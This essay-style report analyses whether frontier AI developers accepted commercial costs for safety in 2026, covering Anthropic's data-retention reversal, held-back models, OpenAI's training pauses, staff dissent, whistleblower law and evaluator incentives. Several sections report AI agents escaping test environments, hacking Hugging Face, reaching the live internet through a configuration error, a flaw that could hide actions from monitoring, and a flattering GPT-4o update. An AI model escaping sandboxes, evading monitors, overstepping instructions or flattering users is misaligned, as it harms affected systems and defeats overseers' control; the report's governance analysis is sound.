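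Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023, so their existence can't be the whole reason for dropping it. Anthropic had hoped other companies would adopt similar commitments, but they hadn't, which is a good reason to reconsider. A pause had also become far more expensive since 2023, and in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The decision fits equally well with Anthropic reconsidering because other companies hadn't followed and with it discarding an inconvenient policy.

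Anthropic's reversal on customer data is easier to assess, because the company wrote down the likely commercial cost beforehand. From June 9, 2026, it kept all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Some business customers previously had agreements under which it kept nothing. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic predicted the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

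Competitors did not adopt a similar data retention rule. In August, OpenAI announced an option for customers who wanted no data kept, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In September, Anthropic promised to replace its rule. Pragya writes in *Anthropic data retention policy changed* that this followed strong feedback from business customers. Anthropic began introducing the new system on November 23, four days after its shares started trading.

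Business customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can now store it on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans it occasionally for signs of an attack. If the software finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the conversation.

This should work well if a criminal has broken into a bank's account, since the bank will want to investigate. It may work much less well if the customer is the attacker. But a bank has good reasons to keep its clients' affairs private, and Anthropic spent months developing the system with more than 100 customers. The new system may preserve most of the protection with much less loss of privacy. Anthropic could settle this by running the same simulated attacks under both systems and publishing how many each one caught.

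### Models that developers held back

Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026. For about four months it gave access only to a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences against hacking. It released the model to the public in June, when its safeguards were ready, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Amodei cited the delay in his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Constantin covers in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026).

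*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, reports that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, so if general access would have raised that by a tenth, the company gave up a little over $1 billion. The post also reports that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

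OpenAI's first pause of the year came in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for it. In July, agents running on the company's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Early results also suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and later said it had restarted that run on August 28. Smaller-scale training continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is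 a serious expense and, unlike the pause, it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

The pause was riskier for OpenAI because its main rival, Anthropic, hadn't stopped. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that pacing AI development means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard.

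In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

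OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

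OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The decision was probably cautious, but it may have cost OpenAI less than it first appears. Few companies would trust their files to an agent that oversteps its instructions, and OpenAI still had a strong model to sell because it had only just released GPT-6 Astra.

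Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting at the time that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful enough. This is the weakest of the cases because the length of the delay and the test results behind it are missing.

Anthropic's latest delay moves the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems,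 according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, stopping completely for six weeks could sacrifice about as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have a year before. But Anthropic didn't stop completely. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, shortly before its listing.

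The techtrenches.dev post complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training really starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the reason given in the prospectus was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and other intellectual property from theft. Shareholders want that protection too, because a thief could copy the company's most valuable asset. Amodei's essay a month later also gave alignment as a reason, which more clearly benefits the public.

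### What else could explain the restraint

Government pressure explains some of the restrictions of 2026, so those restrictions aren't good evidence of voluntary restraint. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release, and that Sam Altman told staff this wasn't the company's preferred long-term approach. It also reports that a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw its top models.

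According to Axios, the GPT-5.6 request was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a launch in advance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos months earlier, so it probably wasn't responding to a formal request. Regulators may still have influenced the later decisions. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review, and a company may hope to avoid compulsory rules by showing restraint.

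Public incidents explain more of OpenAI's behaviour. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had to secure its systems to avoid further damage, lawsuits and lost customers, as almost any company would have. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. Its treatment of Astra supports this to some extent. Astra played no part in the attack, and OpenAI slowed work on it because of internal results that nobody outside could have used against the company. But the attack had probably made OpenAI's staff more willing to take such results seriously.

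Meta's delay has a similar weakness, because one of its Muse models had also hacked another company during a test, as Meta disclosed in August. Anthropic says no incident lay behind its postponed training run, but it disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. These incidents may have made a higher standard seem more urgent even if none of them triggered the delay.

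A shortage of computing power could explain part of the Mythos delay. Anthropic had too little capacity in 2026, and a large model uses much less of it when only a few partners have access. The shortage also reduces the estimated loss of $1 billion, because the company might not have been able to serve the extra customers. But Anthropic introduced its data rule with the public release in June, although it expected the rule to hurt sales. A company waiting only for more chips would have had little reason to do that. Caution probably contributed to the delay, and the shortage may have made it easier to be cautious.

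The explanation could also apply to the postponed training run, since chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason, and its computing plans would show whether it mattered. The explanation fits OpenAI's pauses less well, because OpenAI stopped particular kinds of work that could run code or reach the internet, and its new monitoring increased the computing power it needed.

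A company about to list its shares has reason to release models quickly because investors want growth, but a disaster in the month before the listing could ruin it. Anthropic's postponed training run mostly avoided this conflict. A model that started training in November would have reached customers well after the listing, so the delay didn't reduce the sales that new shareholders would look at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, some investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, which suggests that not all of them saw his warnings as good marketing.

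Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is almost no evidence of how investors viewed the delay or what it cost. The company had already disclosed it in October, so the announcement shouldn't have surprised investors. On the same day, the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes, which forces some funds to buy them.

Developers may also hold back to keep their staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, caution was partly in the company's commercial interest, since it can't build models without researchers. This motive doesn't make the pause less useful, but it suggests that such restraint will last only while the researchers are hard to replace and care about safety.

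These explanations account least well for the restriction of Mythos, which lasted longest, came before the government's first such request, and didn't follow a public disaster involving the model. The restriction is decent evidence that a frontier developer sometimes accepts a large commercial cost for safety. The 11-day pause is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI needed to repair its systems anyway.

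### Why a list of cases gives no rate

Calvin and Amodei each produced a list of nine items in October 2026, and the two lists give very different impressions of Anthropic. Calvin's includes a $500 billion programme of computing deals and the end of the pause commitment. Amodei's includes the Mythos delay and the company's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

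Both lists could be accurate without showing how often Anthropic puts safety first. For example, a hypothetical company faces 100 decisions in which safety and revenue conflict, and chooses safety in 40 and revenue in 60. One outsider compiles a list mainly from company announcements, and another compiles one mainly from leaks.

| Invented example | Mostly announcements | Mostly leaks |
|---|---|---|
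| Decisions for safety on the list | 30 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Decisions for revenue on the list | 10 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Apparent share of decisions for safety | 75% | 14% |

The true share is 40%, and neither outsider has invented anything. Collecting more cases from the same sources wouldn't help, because the longer list would be skewed in the same way.

Near-misses are especially likely to stay private. If a model barely passes its last test, or a manager withdraws a request for an exception just before it is decided, the company has nothing to announce. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users became well known because users noticed the problem at once. OpenAI may have released other updates over similar objections without causing harm, and may have stopped some that would have been worse.

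Outsiders don't see the designs that staff never proposed or the delays they never requested. If engineers know that a safety committee would reject a risky design, they may drop it before the committee meets, so a very effective committee could have no rejections on record. A tester who knows that the launch date won't move may likewise never ask for another week. An outsider who finds no rejections or requests for delay therefore can't tell from that alone whether staff were cautious or under pressure.

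*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates that were still private in November 2026. They concerned unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were far more powerful than those on sale. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources may not be typical, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist.

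A company that keeps a model from the public may still use it to do research and build better products. It loses sales but may gain a lead over rivals that have nothing as good. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. A count of cautious decisions would therefore need to separate models that a company stopped using from models that it only stopped selling.

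### A fairer test

A fairer test would start before anyone knew the results. When a developer began training a model, it would give an outside body its planned dates, its safety tests, the result that would trigger each response and the names of the people who would decide. The outside body could keep these plans secret until after the release. This would have answered the complaint about Anthropic's November date, because the outside body would have had a copy of the original schedule.

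The developer would have to do this for every large model, including those it expected to keep for internal use. It would also report which models it cancelled and why. This would prevent the company from choosing afterwards which cases to mention, though it wouldn't reveal ideas that staff never proposed.

Fixed criteria can turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic argued when it stopped specifying tests in advance. Developers should therefore be free to change them if they record when and why they did so, and what results they had already seen. Outsiders could then compare changes made after good results with changes made after bad ones. A company that looked for flaws in its tests equally often after both would probably be correcting honest mistakes, but critics would have much better evidence of bias than they have now if it found flaws mostly in tests its models had failed.

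Commercial pressure also varies from month to month, and reviewers could use the deposited plans to measure its effect. A company might grant exceptions more readily when a rival had just released a better model, or when its own share sale was close. Outside experts could read the test results without knowing the date, the company or the money involved, and say what the written rules required. Reviewers would then compare the experts' answers with the company's decisions in months of high and low pressure. Hiding the company's identity would be difficult, because experts might recognise a model from its scores.

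Comparing release decisions made under light and heavy commercial pressure would take years. Suppose developers depart from their own criteria in 10% of decisions in quiet months and 30% in months of heavy pressure. Researchers would need about 62 decisions from each kind of month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Five companies making six major release decisions a year each would take about four years to make those 124 decisions, and longer if one kind of month were more common than the other. Counting each capability threshold separately would produce more data, but judgements about the same model, made by the same people in the same week, would be less informative than the same number of independent judgements.

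## What happens when staff raise a safety concern

A company's staff can fail to stop a dangerous model in two ways. They may not see the danger, as motivated reasoning and self-justification would predict. Or some of them may see it but keep quiet, or speak up without effect. The second failure doesn't require bias, so the critics' conclusion could hold even if employees judged their company's models perfectly.

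Failing to notice flaws and failing to report them need different remedies. In a hypothetical company, staff notice 70 of every 100 serious flaws and report half of those, and managers fix 60% of the flaws they hear about, so the company fixes 21. It would fix 27 if it hired testers with no stake in the product who noticed 90 flaws but still reported only half, and 42 if its present staff reported every flaw they noticed.

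*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of the choices open to an unhappy member of an organisation. She can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes her slower to leave and may give her a reason to speak up. Voice tends to work better when the threat of exit is believable, but if the most critical members leave first, the organisation loses the people most likely to complain.

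Hirschman saw a trap for loyal dissenters in Lyndon Johnson's government during the Vietnam War. The worse the policy became, the more an official who opposed the war could tell himself that he needed to stay to moderate it, even as his colleagues learned to expect his objections and discount them. A worried researcher at an AI company could reason the same way, and could be right to stay.

### Objecting without the power to stop a launch

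Much of the evidence on staff speaking up comes from interviews with people hired by technology companies to find ethical problems in their products. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of them formally responsible for ethics, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They also drew on their own fieldwork. One interviewee said her company rewarded her colleagues for revenue, launches and clicks. An executive worried that following rules nobody else followed would put their company at a disadvantage.

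Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff, who nevertheless couldn't order a change before a launch. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean a delay. One former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of somebody's launch.

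Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of it for racial bias in its algorithms. He seems to be an example of the first failure, and he would also have made the second more likely, because a worried colleague would have had to convince him.

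For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. The product managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, although ethics staff tend to think that product managers, who control a product's priorities and schedule, have the real power. Product managers could review their own team's work without asking anyone, but they needed the organisation's support to delay a product. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed or the company had clear principles, although companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways.

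In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its flaws. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers concluded that resistance and inertia inside organisations made the testing less effective.

None of these studies covers the safety teams at today's frontier developers, which are probably in a stronger position. Their companies have published capability thresholds, so a tester who finds that a model has crossed one can cite a rule. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed often had nothing similar to cite. Both groups still need someone more senior to delay a launch.

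### How a concern loses its force

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven of the interviewees did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most said one obstacle was the difficulty of measuring what they achieved, which also made it hard to get credit for it in a performance review.

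Ali and colleagues interviewed an intern who had worked at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing users down, and he never saw evidence that strong. In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argues that a preference for quantified evidence takes authority away from people who report what they have experienced. OpenAI's expert testers were at a similar disadvantage with the flattering GPT-4o update.

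Many ethics staff present their concerns as product problems. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is sensible when the harm would also annoy customers, but it works badly when the victims aren't customers. A model that helps someone make a weapon, for example, may still work well for everyone who pays for it.

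Presenting an ethical concern as a practical one also changes what the company's records show. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who worried that a face-recognition project would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it and steered them towards a less intrusive project. He got what he wanted, but an auditor reading the file later would have found a staffing decision and no sign of an ethical objection.

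Companies can also lose track of a concern when they reorganise. The intern's team had three different bosses in three months. Ethics staff rely on personal relationships because they lack formal authority, so each reorganisation can separate them from allies they spent months winning over. At OpenAI, the team working on how to control future superhuman systems broke up in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research. That could be a better way to organise safety work, but it left nobody in charge of a team devoted solely to controlling superhuman systems.

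### The cost to the person who speaks

Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work and interviewed 21 of them. What happened after an engineer raised a concern depended a lot on how much it threatened the business. One engineer reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes, and his company investigated and corrected it. On another project, he objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates and could wrongly deny people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

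Refusal sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he wouldn't put patients at risk with a rushed update, and the company reconsidered whether it needed the update. Others resigned and learned that the company had simply replaced them. The engineers volunteered for the study because they had concerns to describe, so the study can't show how often either outcome occurs.

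Engineers found it harder to object if they had families to support or work visas to protect, and easier if they had savings. This complicates the case against paying staff in equity. Once an Anthropic employee can sell several million dollars' worth of shares, she no longer needs the job and can risk angering her manager. Until she sells, though, a public warning may lower the price she gets. Some engineers also found it harder to object to a boss they liked, and paying staff in cash instead would not change that.

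IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on for their current employer, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. Many had evidently seen a problem and stayed in their jobs. The survey covered software work in general, which usually has lower stakes than a frontier release.

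An ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study left his company because he realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. The company lost the person most likely to raise the alarm, even though nobody had silenced him and there had been no incident.

### Google and Meta

Many people in the field took Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, as a warning. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions, including learning who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment at once. She says it fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean,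 who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that her team had submitted it a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks.

In February 2021, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Even if Google applied its rules correctly both times, their colleagues saw it lose both leaders of its ethics research within three months. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as a sign of how risky this work can be for someone from a marginalised group.

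In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Meta, then called Facebook, gave internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. In one slide about Instagram, staff had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Mark Zuckerberg asked why Meta would have built a large research programme if it wanted to ignore the results.

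One answer to Zuckerberg's question is that a company can want to know about a harm without wanting the public to know, especially if fixing it would reduce the time people spend on its product. Haugen's documents show that Meta's researchers could study unwelcome subjects and report bad news to their colleagues. They don't establish whether Meta then did enough, because that depends on decisions the researchers didn't make.

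### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can usually say more after they leave, but for several years OpenAI's exit agreements took away much of that freedom. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Those who signed also could not mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

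Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. OpenAI soon told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

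OpenAI never used the clause, but that is weak reassurance, because the threat could have kept people quiet without being carried out. The agreements also make earlier departures harder to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing may have had no complaints, or may have stayed quiet to keep her shares. Her former colleagues couldn't tell which, so they had less evidence for judging whether their own doubts were reasonable.

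Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise the company. It said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of AI's risks weren't yet illegal. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that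 debate was important.

A hotline for safety concerns helps only if staff trust it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 25% for its provisions on speaking up. The framework refers staff to a separate policy on raising concerns, but doesn't itself guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The score covers only the framework, so staff may be better protected in practice than it suggests.

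Employees may also hold back when outside reviewers question them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that this is a particular risk when everyone at the company gains from a release or a rise in its value. An employee who reports a breach then puts her colleagues' money at risk as well as her own, and they may find out that she reported it. She may also be unsure whether her confidentiality agreement lets her answer the reviewers' questions.

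### Three resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, quoted by Scripps News, she warned that users had confided their medical fears and relationship problems to the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to hold their attention and influence them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI had promised in January that advertisements wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers and that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers. That promise doesn't fully answer Hitzig, because it covers present practice and she was mainly predicting what a commercial incentive would do over time. Her essay doesn't prove that OpenAI will break the promise, however.

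Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week, planning to study poetry. In his resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he praised his colleagues' integrity and willingness to make difficult decisions. He did not name any model or decision. In a footnote, he said he had written about these pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them.

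This makes his letter hard to assess. The documents might describe serious failures or ordinary frustrations, and only people inside Anthropic can check. He had evidently spoken up before he left, and he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency, so the company had allowed at least some of it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were locked in a race to get there first.

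Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. In Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The two statements are consistent if he objects to building such systems in a race at all, however carefully each company follows its own rules.

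His concession is fairly good evidence for Anthropic, since he was urging other researchers to reconsider their work and had good reason to mention any scandal he knew of. But he worked there only briefly, on improving training, so he may have seen little of how the company decides on releases. The shares he still owned in OpenAI gave him some reason to want Anthropic to do badly, but he attacked both companies, and a public backlash against the industry would have hurt him too.

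*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Two of its senior researchers responded to Coxon publicly while staying at the company. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

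People who feared for their jobs would be unlikely to write this under their own names, so Anthropic seems to tolerate a good deal of criticism of the industry by its staff. Criticism of a particular release would test that tolerance more, because it would embarrass the company more and the evidence for it would usually be confidential.

### Signing together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan. The signatories, who included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Two years earlier, the "Right to Warn" letter had 13 signatures.

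A joint letter protects its signers, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of people it needs. This one was also unusually easy to sign, because the signers asked for tools that the whole industry could use and didn't have to say that their own employer had released something dangerous. The signatures are still useful evidence that many insiders are worried about the pace of development, since a slowdown could reduce the value of the signers' shares. They are much weaker evidence of whether those insiders would have blocked any model that their companies released.

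Nolan links the letter to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. OpenAI gave other reasons for its pause, so the letter was at most one of several influences.

Letters have changed company policy before. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 collective actions by technology workers and examines several successful campaigns. In 2018, after about 4,000 Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, the company decided not to renew it and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. Staff who win a concession this way may have to keep defending it, even after some of the people who won it have left.

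### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the main whistleblower rules written for frontier AI. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and no contract can take this right away.

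Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and inform their directors at least every quarter. This should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning, though the directors don't have to agree with it.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on training, might not have qualified. Hitzig's worry about advertising would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Sharma's job was closer to the kind the law covers, and he could have taken qualifying evidence to the attorney general, but SB 53 wouldn't have let him post his internal documents online. Contractors do a lot of model testing, but the law doesn't protect them because they aren't employees. *The California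 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had called their status a central question for any such law.

There is a further gap when a safety framework leaves room for judgment. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an employee who sees her company ignore a written threshold can report a breach. If the framework requires only "sufficient" safeguards and her managers have decided in good faith that theirs are sufficient, there may be no breach to report. She can still rely on the rule about dangers, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. The tester in the earlier invented example, who thought a filter's 2% failure rate was too high, might struggle to meet that standard even if the tester was right about the rate.

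Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or to their managers. American securities law protects staff of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. Staff can use it to report a safety problem indirectly if the company has told shareholders something different. Haugen used a similar argument when she took Meta's documents to the SEC. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press, but it applies only to breaches of EU law.

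Stronger protection for whistleblowers is worthwhile partly because much of the evidence is secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that intellectual property rights often hide the information outsiders need to hold a company to account, and that whistleblowers may be one of the few sources of it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends paying whistleblowers, protecting them, letting them report anonymously and advising them before they report. Since everyone in the sample blew the whistle, the cases can't show directly what would have persuaded people who stayed silent to speak up.

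SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. An employee with $10 million in shares who expects her report to lower the price by 5% stands to lose $500,000. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so even 30% of that would leave her $200,000 worse off. A much larger reward could exceed her loss, but it would also give her a financial reason to see violations, and investigators would have to discount her report.

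### Who is left to answer a survey

Departures also affect later attempts to find out what staff think. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 safety staff doubt that its models are safe and 60 are confident that they are. Each year, 25% of the doubters and 5% of the confident staff leave. If the company replaces nobody and nobody changes their mind, the share of doubters falls from 40% to about 34% after one year and 25% after three. A manager who surveyed staff every year might conclude that they were becoming more confident.

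Interviews with critics have the same weakness. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, so a second round at the same companies would have missed them. Many of the people Ali and colleagues contacted declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. A company's own survey may therefore miss the most worried employees because they have left, and outside studies may miss them because they aren't allowed to talk.

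The departure of worried staff probably has less effect on opinion at Anthropic, where few people leave. Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, the opposite of what should happen if worried people steadily leave. But he was describing fear of AI in general. People who are very afraid of AI but convinced that their own company should build it first have the least reason to leave. A developer could measure the effect by asking everyone who resigns the same questions it asks the staff who remain, and publishing both sets of answers.

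## Ways to separate the judges from the gain

Stronger protection for staff who speak up would help a developer use what its staff know, but people who gain from a release would still decide whether it goes ahead. Part of that decision could go to people inside or outside the company who don't gain from the release. Other industries have tried most of the possible arrangements, with mixed results.

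Independence is the condition of a judge whose pay, career and access don't depend on the verdict. Four questions help to measure it:

- Who chooses the judge?
- Who pays her?
- Who grants her access to the evidence?
- Who decides what she may publish?

A company that chooses its own judge can pick a lenient one, and a company that pays her can hire somebody else next time. If it controls her access, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If it controls publication, the public may never hear of a bad verdict. Company control over any one of these can undermine a review, even when the other three are independent. For example, a judge with charitable funding and complete freedom to publish would learn little if the company showed her only its best results.

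### Cash for the people who judge risk

Developers could pay their risk evaluators entirely in cash. This would be cheap, because only a small part of the staff does this work. If a company gives 100 evaluators $600,000 each in shares every year, replacing those shares with cash would cost $60 million a year, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026.

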